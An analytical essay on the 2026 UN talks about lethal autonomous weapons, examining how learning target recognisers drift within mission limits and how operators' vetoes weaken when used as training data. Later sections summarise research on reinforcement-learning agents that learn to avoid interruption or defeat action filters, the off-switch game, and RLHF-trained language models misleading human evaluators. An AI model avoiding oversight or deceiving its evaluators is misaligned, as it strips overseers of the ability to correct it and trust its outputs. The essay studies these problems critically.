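| August 2026 | Chair's suggestions | Within paragraph 38 | Paragraph 39 |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Paragraph 37(d) | Paragraph 38 |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | Paragraph 36(d) | Paragraph 37 |

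On 3 September the chair presented the revised draft and, according to a United Nations transcript, said the changes to paragraph 37(d) were mainly stylistic. The chair explained that the text now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. Delegates then discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal evening meeting. By the next day the clause had moved to 36(d), and Türkiye's delegate said it left room for autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised.

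These statements suggest that the adopted clause replaced "significantly" with some form of "material", but they do not establish whether it still names machine learning. Deleting that reference would have been more than a stylistic change, so if it was removed, that probably happened in an earlier draft or during the final night of talks. The authoritative wording is in paragraph 36(d) of the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Without the reference, a duty that covers any modification by the system would still include modification through learning, but the programme office could make its argument more easily.

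The change to "material" may be an improvement. "Significantly" suggests size, whereas lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision. If a drone extended its search area by 200 metres, the change would be small, but it would be material if the extra strip contained a school and the commander would not have approved the extension. On this reading, it would also be natural to compare each change with the original order, which would help with small changes that add up. States would still apply the test to their own weapons, and outsiders would not normally see the result.

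### When the meaning of "tank" changes

The clause also depends on what counts as a mission parameter. The December draft does not define the term, but another measure in the same list mentions types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. A commander might order the drone to attack tanks within 30 square kilometres for four hours, with no more than six engagements. The drone could stay within all four limits and still change what it attacks.

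This is possible because the drone has no access to the commander's idea of a tank. It strikes any vehicle for which

*f*(*x*, *θ*, *m*) ≥ 0.8

where *f* is now the score for "tank" and 0.8 is the threshold. Suppose a tracked farm tractor scores 0.74 at take-off. Over the next two hours the drone sees several tanks covered in mud and adjusts its parameters *θ* so that it recognises them more reliably. The same tractor now scores 0.83. The order is still to attack tanks, and the area, duration and maximum number of engagements are the same as before, but the tractor has become a target.

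The target type has arguably changed, because in practice "tank" means whatever the model scores above the threshold. The clause would then forbid most learning by the target recogniser during a mission, at least where the effect was material. But this reading is hard to square with the December draft, whose provision on reviewing modified weapons refers separately to their "target identification, selection, and engagement functions". This suggests that the drafters did not regard those functions as mission parameters.

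The clause has a similar weakness when a model is retrained between missions. Engineers make the change, so there is human intervention, but the clause does not require them to understand its effects. If training on last week's vetoes has led the new version to make errors that operators tend to miss, the engineers can still release it without breaching the clause.

An army could close much of the gap by making the approved model version one of the mission parameters. Any change to *θ* during the flight would then be a change to the mission. The army would also need to limit the stored memory *m*, since even a drone with a frozen model could give the tractor a higher score because of what it had seen earlier.

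### Predictability and the review of modified weapons

Other provisions in the UN drafts apply more directly to the target recogniser. Under the December text, states were asked to review, for compliance with IHL, any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. A change that led a drone to classify tractors as tanks would meet this description even if all the drone's mission parameters stayed the same.

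A United Nations transcript records a debate on this provision on 2 September. Ukraine's delegate opposed suggestions to merge it with the general duty to review weapons or leave it out, arguing that one provision deals with new weapons and the other with changes to existing ones. The United Kingdom proposed reviewing changes with a "material impact", because materiality is a more familiar standard in legal reviews. The next day, the chair's draft used "material" throughout and still had sub-paragraphs in the section on legal reviews.

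A review suits weekly retraining better than learning in flight. Lawyers could examine a new version before it is used, though perhaps not every week, but they cannot examine a change that takes effect seconds after it happens. The December draft leaves open who has to make a modification for the duty to review to apply. If the duty covers changes that a weapon makes to itself, it would in effect ban a drone whose targeting changes materially in flight, because those changes could never be reviewed in time. If it covers only changes made by people, it would not apply to the drone until the drone landed.

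Predictability had a less certain place in the text. Acheson reports that in January some participants wanted the group to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July the draft required all three, along with explainability. The ICRC saw this requirement and the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects as together implementing the IHL ban on indiscriminate attacks. Its August list of further provisions for a treaty included a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which would reduce the harm a target recogniser could do if learning changed it. The list contained no separate ban on learning.

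Several delegations then asked for a qualifier. Australia wanted the text to call for systems that are "adequately" predictable and explainable, and Singapore supported "adequately" or "sufficiently". A qualifier is reasonable because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but these words leave each state to decide how much drift to accept. A government could regard a rise in the false-target rate from 3 to 5 per cent as adequately predictable if its engineers had expected some deterioration.

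The British delegate also suggested replacing "traceable" with "explainable". The delegate described traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and considered it closely related to explainability. The difference matters for a weapon that learns, because an explanation of how the drone scores vehicles today does not help an investigator who needs to know why last Tuesday's version struck a tractor. The investigator can find out only if the army kept the parameters and memory the drone was using at the time.

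In the 3 September draft the chair made a further concession. Because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system, the chair changed the wording to ensuring that it "can be understood". This seems realistic, but it could weaken the position of operators. Engineers might understand version 30 of the drone's model while the operator still relies on training for version 12. In January a few observers had asked the group to specify that modifications must lead to new training and technical support, which would address this problem more directly.

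The chair also deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations had objected to its treaty language, and the chair thought a softer version might dilute existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the text does less to stop a state from developing a weapon that can modify itself without limit and deciding later whether it could ever use the weapon lawfully.

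### The choice before the Review Conference

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Consensus did not make the text law. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and France's delegate reminded the others during the last week that they were not negotiating a treaty.

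Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but still wanted to use the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but gave states enough to begin negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It also wanted negotiations to start, and argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

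The convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, was to make the next decision. The group's report recommended that states use the conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue its work. Neither recommendation called for treaty negotiations. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, and Türkiye's delegate had opposed using its work as the basis for a legally binding instrument. Under a consensus rule, the states that favoured a treaty could not outvote Russia and Türkiye.

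The report left open whether the elements would be legally binding. If states turn them into a treaty, its parties could have a legal duty to prevent a weapon from changing its own mission parameters. If states adopt only a political declaration, the clause would have roughly the same standing as NATO's principles.

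## The view that limits set before launch are enough

A rule that a weapon must not change its own mission still allows it to change a good deal within that mission. Several governments and military writers think this is right. In their view, people exercise judgement when they choose the target type, area, duration and rules for attacking, and a weapon that stays within those choices is carrying out a human decision. A drone sent to destroy tanks in one valley for four hours may change its route, its search pattern and perhaps even how it recognises a tank, because its mission is still the same.

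This view is appealing largely because it fits how people think about ordinary weapons. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell, yet few people would say the shell is out of human control, because the crew chose the gun, the target and the moment to fire. The comparison is harder to make for a weapon that changes after people have made those choices and before it strikes.

### Authorising changes in advance

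On 1 September 2026 the UN group discussed a version of the mission-parameters clause that would bar a weapon from substantially modifying its parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. According to a UN transcript, Israel's delegate wanted the clause to bar only modifications that violate IHL. The delegate argued that lawful updates can happen within legal and technical constraints that people defined earlier, without anyone acting in real time. (The UN produces these transcripts by automatic speech recognition, so they are more reliable for positions than for exact wording.)

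This has some attraction, because it seems odd to require an operator's permission when a drone changes its parameters for the better, for example by shifting its search away from a village. But commanders often set limits that are stricter than the law. Suppose a commander keeps the drone 5 kilometres from a border to avoid drawing in a neighbouring state. The drone learns that tanks hide near the border and moves its boundary 3 kilometres closer. It may have broken no rule of IHL, so Israel's version would not apply, yet the commander has lost control of an important limit. Israel's version also adds little to existing law, which already forbids unlawful attacks by any weapon.

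If no person applies the test in real time, engineers must already have turned IHL into constraints that software can check. This is fairly easy for a map boundary or a list of protected buildings, but not for the judgement that civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain.

Other delegations disagreed about whose permission should count. China was concerned that the clause would prevent people from authorising a weapon to change its parameters after activation. Belgium, by contrast, worried that a weapon might propose a change to someone working for the manufacturer, who would then approve it, and wanted a human operating the system to give the approval instead.

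Türkiye reads the clause as still allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits a human has authorised. This reading does not bind other states, but it seems natural for a clause about changes to the parameters themselves. According to a United Nations transcript, the functions Türkiye named on 4 September were navigation and self-protection, which are easy cases. Türkiye did not mention learning, but on its reading the drone that came to classify tractors as tanks would also have stayed within its limits.

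Much therefore depends on how specific the advance authorisation is. A commander could use a map to decide that the drone may extend its search by up to 10 square kilometres to the east, away from a town. An authorisation to "adapt as necessary" might satisfy the clause equally well, but the commander would have decided almost nothing about what the drone may do.

### The argument from air defence

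Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Its delegate thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon could still abort by itself.

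Singapore's argument is convincing for a single engagement, but less so for a whole deployment. An air-defence battery may stand guard for weeks and fire for a few seconds on one of those days. Its crew cannot overrule it during those seconds, but they can read the log that evening and switch the system off if it has begun to mistake civilian aircraft for missiles. Air defence therefore supports setting limits in advance for each engagement much more than it supports leaving a changing system alone until the deployment ends.

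Finland's point depends on what triggers the abort. If the drone relies on the same recogniser that has drifted, it may not abort when the target is a tractor, because it can no longer reliably identify one.

### Weapons as extensions of the user's will

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends control in advance more systematically. Wood argues that machines carry out processes people set up and do not decide anything themselves, so controlling the rules a weapon follows matters more than controlling each shot. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and leaves the room is still responsible for the temperature, even though the thermostat makes every adjustment.

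A user can narrow what a weapon might do by choosing its hardware, the place and time of the attack, and the criteria for selecting targets. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to distinguish tanks from cars, but cannot distinguish them from bulldozers. A user who knows this can keep the weapon away from construction sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood would still say the weapon was under meaningful human control, much as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling where every fragment lands.

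This idea of control is fairly undemanding, and meeting it does not make the attack lawful. Wood accepts that using an unpredictable weapon may breach the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. The argument also requires a competent user who can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do. If retraining leads the anti-tank weapon to confuse tanks with heavy lorries, which travel at night, the user's precaution will no longer prevent the weapon's mistake.

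Wood does not extend the defence to weapons that learn in the field. A footnote calls human control over the program "a crucial assumption" that rules out systems able to learn while in use, and the conclusion lists such systems among the weapons that probably ought not to be deployed. Wood therefore supports states such as Israel on unsupervised weapons, but not on a weapon that changes how it recognises targets during a mission. The exclusion does not cover retraining between missions, though by Wood's standard of competence users would need to learn the weaknesses of each new version.

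However, one of Wood's example thermostats uses machine learning to get better at detecting how warm its owner feels, and Wood counts it as under the owner's control. So learning by itself does not seem to destroy control. The thermostat may differ from a learning weapon because the range of its possible errors is narrow and well known. A weapon whose learning stayed within similarly narrow bounds might also count as under control, although Wood does not draw this conclusion.

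Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets to people, because they may defer to it and stop exercising their own will. The drone that nominates vehicles and waits for approval resembles such software. On Wood's account, it could be under weaker human control than the same drone flying alone on a mission that a commander thought through beforehand.

### A checklist for commanders

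*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph published by the US Army War College, tries to turn this general view into instructions. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. The existing US directive explains how to develop such weapons but gives commanders little guidance on using them. Deveraux notes that the word "appropriate" appears in the directive nearly two dozen times.

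The proposed framework has four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Under certification, operators would qualify through coursework and simulated missions, and one organisation would be responsible for doctrine and training. Under authority, when a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, that planning would count as the human judgement that policy requires. Commanders of a joint task force or a division might approve the most controversial weapons, such as those operating deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could approve others.

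The restrictions would include a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, target types and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Staffs would also have to identify the conditions that justify using the weapon, such as jammed communications or a lack of air support. For accountability, the army would investigate unintended engagements and could record them in a database modelled on the aviation safety database.

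An army could adapt most of this to a weapon that learns. It could add the model version to the checklist and require operators to requalify when the weapon's typical errors change. The part on authority is harder to adapt. If good planning is enough to satisfy the judgement requirement, a staff could meet it in June by planning carefully with error rates measured in January, even if the weapon has changed since. Deveraux also expects that explaining a weapon's behaviour may be less feasible than the directive assumes, and suggests relying more on audits afterwards. An audit might well establish that retraining caused a weapon to strike a tractor, but only after the strike.

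### Norway and Pakistan on reassessment

Norway's delegate accepted that a decision made before activation can be enough, but denied that it always is. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway relied on the duty of constant care for civilians in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Norway reads this duty as requiring people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. It therefore wanted the text to require that people remain able to act on their judgement, including after a reassessment.

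Norway also told Singapore that it did not think its proposal required constant direct control. Under the proposal, if the law calls for a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This could allow an air-defence system to fire without permission but still require that its crew be able to change its settings between attacks.

Pakistan was concerned about a draft sentence that let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided" they determined that the attack would comply with IHL. Its delegate feared that this determination could replace control. A state might meet the requirement by making a forecast in good faith, regardless of whether it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

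The distinction is especially useful for learning weapons, because the weapon itself may change. A commander who studies the latest trial results has taken care, but if the drone then flies out of radio range and its recogniser gets worse, the commander has no capacity to respond.

Israel objected to the same sentence for a different reason, which was that it did not want the text to require a human determination for each use. It argued that the paragraph should deal with the legal result and let states choose how to reach it. The United States moved partway towards the position of Norway and Pakistan by proposing measures, where feasible, to monitor a weapon and to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. It was responding to a concern raised by Ireland and others that a long time might pass between a human judgement and its effects.

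The revised draft of 3 September added a feasibility qualifier to the paragraph on the factors that people should consider. In another United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka's delegate warned that the qualifier could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. The worry seems justified for weapons that learn, because an army's own choices partly determine what is feasible. If it sends drones beyond radio range without arranging any later contact, it has made reassessment infeasible.

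Delegates also disagreed about word order. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because the older phrase, "human judgment and control", could suggest continuous supervision. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest a machine controlling itself. Both Türkiye's statement of 4 September and the chair's later summary use the newer order.

### What drift does inside fixed limits

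Suppose the permitted area holds 36 civilian vehicles, and the drone has a good recogniser that wrongly classes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks. If the drone scores each vehicle once, the expected number of wrong nominations is

36 × 0.01 = 0.36

Now suppose that the false-alarm rate drifts to 5 per cent as the model learns. The expected number becomes

36 × 0.05 = 1.8

When the drone flies without an operator, nobody can veto these nominations, so each becomes a strike. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike rises from about 30 to 84 per cent. Yet the drone has stayed in its area, finished on time and attacked only what it classed as tanks.

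The calculation multiplies the number of civilian vehicles the drone scores by its false-alarm rate. Limits on area and duration reduce the number of vehicles scored, and a limit on engagements caps the result. The table compares several limits at the 5 per cent rate, assuming that no real tanks use up engagements and that the drone meets civilian vehicles evenly across the area and over time.

| Limit | Expected wrong strikes | Is there a fixed ceiling? |
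|---|---|---|
| Target type "tank" only | 1.8 | No, beyond the 36 vehicles present |
| Half the area | 0.9 | Only the 18 vehicles present |
| Half the time | 0.9 | Only the 18 vehicles scored |
| Six engagements | About 1.8 | Six |
| One engagement, then new approval | About 0.84 before that approval | One |

The limit of six engagements rarely takes effect at this rate, so it does little about moderate drift. It is much more useful if something goes badly wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent, the drone would make 18 wrong strikes on average without the limit, which would stop it at six. This works only if the counter is separate from the model that learns. The limit must also apply to the whole operation, because ten drones with six engagements each could destroy all 36 vehicles.

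By 1 September the chair had removed the number of engagements from the list of suggested limits. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but others, including Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC, wanted the limit restored. Norway thought that capping the number of engagements before reauthorisation was a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with the commander's intent. The table supports Norway's view, at least if the cap is low. China wanted to drop scale, duration and area from the list but keep target types, the limit that is least effective against a drifting recogniser.

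Limiting flight time has a further benefit when the drone learns in flight, because it leaves less time for drift. Suppose the drone scores nine civilian vehicles an hour, and its rate of wrong strikes on them climbs steadily from 1 to 5 per cent over four hours. The expected number of wrong strikes is 1.08 for the full flight but only 0.36 if the drone lands after two hours. This benefit disappears if the drone carries what it learned into the next flight. Two two-hour flights would then produce the same expected 1.08 wrong strikes as one four-hour flight. To keep the benefit, technicians would have to restore the approved model and memory before each launch.

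Limits on target type protect against changes in a target's legal status. The ICRC's proposed restriction to objects that are military by nature is meant to exclude targets that can regain civilian protection, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians in the afternoon. Banning attacks on buses removes that risk, but it does not help if the recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank.

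Commanders might also get a "dial" for trading false alarms against missed targets. Major Bryan Jack, a US Army legal adviser, reports in the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* that researchers are studying one. He argues that existing law is sufficient for imperfect autonomous weapons, and that limits such as the ICRC's should be optional settings. For the drone, turning the dial might mean raising the score needed for a strike from 0.8 to 0.9. But if learning pushes the scores of tractors above 0.9, the drone could strike them even at the cautious setting. At the symposium Jack describes, none of the technical experts would specify what accuracy to expect from such weapons, even 10 to 15 years from now.

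The view is strongest where the area contains no civilians. Deveraux cites a 2018 US paper that describes an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, where using it would resemble firing artillery at the same area. The weapon's target recognition could get much worse without endangering civilians, as long as none arrived after launch and the weapon stayed inside the area.

Elsewhere, a commander needs a recent measurement of the false-alarm rate, and the UN text became less helpful on this point in its last two days. The draft of 3 September still called for predictability, reliability and traceability. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version dropped all three, along with explainability and the references to design and development, the stage at which engineers would build in many of the limits. According to the chair's account in a UN transcript, the text kept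 the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. A commander could use that requirement to ask for the current false-alarm rate, but it is weaker than a duty to field reliable weapons, because a commander could understand that the rate has risen to 5 per cent and still launch the drone.

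## The view that a veto weakens once the system learns from it

Instead of depending on a commander's forecast, an army can have an operator check every target the system nominates and veto the wrong ones that limits on area and time would let through. Critics argue that this safeguard gets weaker when engineers use the vetoes as training data, because retraining removes the mistakes operators notice and may leave, or even multiply, the ones they miss. The evidence comes from theory and from experiments on language models, so it supports the claim that the effect can happen more than any estimate of how large it would be in a weapon.

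### What a veto records

When engineers retrain the drone's model on the log, they train it to predict the operator's decision from the image. The model therefore learns which vehicles operators approve as targets, and these match the lawful targets only if the operators are always right.

A veto also doesn't show why the operator rejected the target unless the reason is recorded. The target may be a civilian truck, a real tank parked beside a clinic, or a vehicle that another drone has already hit. If the log records only "vetoed", training will treat the tank beside the clinic as evidence that such vehicles are not tanks, and the model may give lower scores to tanks in open country. Operators could avoid this by choosing a reason from a short list, which would help the model learn why a target was wrong. But the list would not help with wrong nominations that operators approved, because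 they noticed no error to explain.

Later events rarely correct the log. After a strike, the army may send another drone to assess the damage and discover that the "gun" was a farm trailer. But after a veto, the vehicle drives away and often nobody finds out whether it was a civilian truck or a military lorry, so the operator's decision remains its only label. The log also omits vehicles that the drone never nominated.

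How much harm this does depends on which mistakes the operators make. Suppose the model cannot distinguish towed guns under camouflage nets from farm trailers under tarpaulins, so it gives them all about the same score. If operators approve every real gun, the score that best predicts their decisions is

approval share = *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)

where *t* is the share of these vehicles that really are guns and *c* is the catch rate for the trailers. With 60 guns and 20 trailers in the log, *t* is 0.75. If operators catch only half of the trailers, the approval share is 0.875. The drone nominates anything that scores at least 0.8, so after retraining it will nominate every vehicle with this appearance, including some that the old version scored too low. With correct labels, the score would have been 0.75 and the drone would have stopped nominating them, at the cost of missing the guns.

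If operators had caught 90 per cent of the trailers, the approval share would have been 0.775, also below the threshold. So learning from vetoes can work well when operators miss a few vehicles of every kind, but goes wrong when they keep missing the same kind. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of ways to train language models, describes a similar pattern. Training can tolerate some noise in the checker's verdicts, but wrong approvals generally do more damage than wrong rejections. Consistent wrong rejections mostly slow learning, whereas wrong approvals that a model can exploit may leave it stuck at a poor level or make its performance collapse.

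### Fewer vetoes and more wrong strikes

Suppose the drones make 1,000 nominations in a month and 100 of them are wrong. Eighty are obvious mistakes, such as fuel trucks, and operators catch them all. The other 20 are trailers that look like guns, and operators catch half. Operators therefore catch 90 per cent of the mistakes and miss 10. Engineers then retrain the model to predict approvals. The table compares that month with the next, assuming that operators approve every correct nomination and catch each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

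| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Obvious mistakes | 80 | 24 |
| Trailers that look like guns | 20 | 36 |
| All wrong nominations | 100 | 60 |
| Vetoes | 90 | 42 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong nominations approved | 10 | 18 |
| Approval rate | 91% | 95.8% |

The only figures here that the army routinely sees are the number of nominations, the vetoes and the approval rate. Vetoes have fallen by more than half, so the system looks better. The model alone is better, since 94 per cent of its nominations are now correct, up from 90 per cent. But the drone and its operators together now make 18 wrong strikes, up from 10.

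A lower catch rate does not always mean more wrong strikes. If retraining had cut the obvious mistakes to 24 and left the trailers at 20, operators would have caught 34 of 44 wrong nominations, or 77 per cent. Wrong strikes would have stayed at 10, and operators would have had fewer mistakes to catch. The extra strikes in the table come from the additional trailers. With 60 wrong nominations, operators would need to catch at least 50, or 83 per cent, to keep wrong strikes at 10.

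The weakened veto is also still much better than none, because without it all 60 wrong nominations would become strikes. The army may mistakenly treat the falling number of vetoes as a reason to rely on operators less.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same loop for AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks in several steps and asks a person to approve some of them. They argue that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success, training can favour outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever the action people approve is not the correct one. They also warn that a falling rate of disagreement may reflect operators who have stopped objecting, not a better system. In the table, however, the vetoes fall while the operators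 remain as alert as ever. The work is a position paper and reports no experiment.

### When interruptions change what an agent learns

The drone's recogniser learns from labelled images. A more advanced drone might also learn where to search, by trying routes and receiving a numerical reward for good results. This is reinforcement learning, and the learning system is usually called an agent. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether such an agent would learn to avoid interruption by its operators.

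Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions change the task the robot is learning by lowering the average reward for going out to about 0.5. The robot then has a reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

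Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many agents keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the agent moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced. A method called Q-learning does this by

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

where *r* is the reward received, *s′* is the new situation, *α* sets the size of the adjustment, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over all the actions *a′* available in the new situation. A second method, Sarsa, uses almost the same formula:

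*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next. If an operator forces the agent to turn back, *a′* is "turn back", and its low value lowers the estimate for the step that led to it. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action, whether or not the operator allows it.

Suppose a drone can search a northern or a southern area. The northern search is worth 10, but operators call the drone home 40 per cent of the time because friendly helicopters cross the area. The southern search is worth 8, and operators never interrupt it because they have no video from there. If we ignore *γ* and count a recall as 0, Q-learning's estimate for the north settles at 10, so the drone keeps going there. Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the drone goes south. The Sarsa drone has learned to search where operators don't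 interrupt it, although its program contains nothing about operators.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning the agent eventually learns to act as if no further interruption would occur. The proof covers settings with a finite number of situations and requires that the agent keep trying every action, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start. They also proved that ordinary Sarsa lacks this property but gains it with a small change. When an operator intervenes, the modified version updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced on it.

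Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result to any override of an agent's actions. They found that methods which search for the behaviour that earns the most reward have an incentive to avoid overrides, either by steering towards situations with fewer of them or by choosing actions that do not trigger them. Engineers could produce the same effect by hand, for example by training ten versions of the drone's software and releasing the one with the fewest vetoes. Experiments have also found AI agents getting around oversight. Langlois and Everitt mention one that learned to defeat a filter on its actions.

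The favorable result for Q-learning does not extend to a drone that uses approval as its reward. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that designers had already chosen a correct reward and that an interruption changes only the agent's action. If the drone earns 1 for an approved nomination and 0 for a vetoed one, the veto changes *r*, which appears in both formulas. Q-learning would then learn to avoid vetoes just as Sarsa would. Removing the veto from the reward would prevent this, but the drone would learn nothing from the operator's correction and might nominate the same fuel truck again the next day.

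### When it pays to wait for a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a second formal result, about the value of asking a person at all. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

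0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e* in either case, the value of waiting becomes

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

At an error rate of 0.4, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At higher error rates, waiting is worse than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err less when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

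Learning changes this balance. If the action is good with probability *p* and the person errs at rate *e*, the advantage of waiting over acting is 10(1 − *p* − *e*), so waiting helps only while *e* is below the machine's own error rate, 1 − *p*. The person must be wrong less than 40 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of actions are good, and less than 6 per cent of the time when 94 per cent are good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. A robot that has little uncertainty about its goal and models the person as fallible has less incentive to let the person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

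The drone in the example has no such choice, but the army can change the settings so that the drone no longer waits for approval. The log will probably mislead the officers who decide. After retraining, operators approve 95.8 per cent of nominations, but only 94 per cent are correct. An officer who takes the approval rate as the model's accuracy will therefore think the case for removing the operator is stronger than it is.

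The calculation also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Wrongly vetoing a strike on a tank may let it survive another day, but wrongly approving a strike on a truck may kill civilians, and IHL does not let a commander simply trade one for the other. If operators almost never veto a real target, their decisions remain useful however accurate the model becomes. In the table they veto no real targets, so waiting always helps.

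### Experiments on human approval

The most direct test of the argument used language models. Developers often train these with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and further training rewards outputs that the second model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or only better at getting approval.

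The researchers used two kinds of task. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general user preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for what human checkers tend to do.

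Approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The next table shows the main result as a catch rate, using only questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Wrong outputs caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Question answering, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
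| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators had not become careless, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). But its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs misled people far less often and accuracy improved. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

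Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the best it could do was learn to sound convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

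Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they found no sign of the model exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, so they have not shown how evaluators would have judged the corrected model. Even so, the figures in the table probably overstate what happens in a well-built training process.

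The critique is less reassuring for weapons than for chatbots. It implies that approval is a poor guide when the people or models giving it lack the information to recognise the truth. An operator with a few seconds of blurred video may be in that position, and retraining cannot recover details the camera never captured. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback. They distinguish users' feedback from the ratings of people hired to evaluate outputs, and a drone operator whose approvals become training data resembles a user more than a hired evaluator.

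Newer experiments suggest a partial remedy. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a language model that was trained with a faulty reward but told, for each example, how strict the evaluator was. When the model was then run with a label for a strict evaluator, it wrongly agreed 21.6 per cent of the time, down from 47.9 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. Shuffled labels brought no improvement, which indicates that the information about strictness caused the gains. However, the method worked in only six of nine training runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing.

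An army could try something similar by recording how each decision was made. It would label an approval given after two minutes with a clear picture differently from one given after three seconds. But the labels would have to be accurate, and a method that fails in a third of runs would need checking after every retraining.

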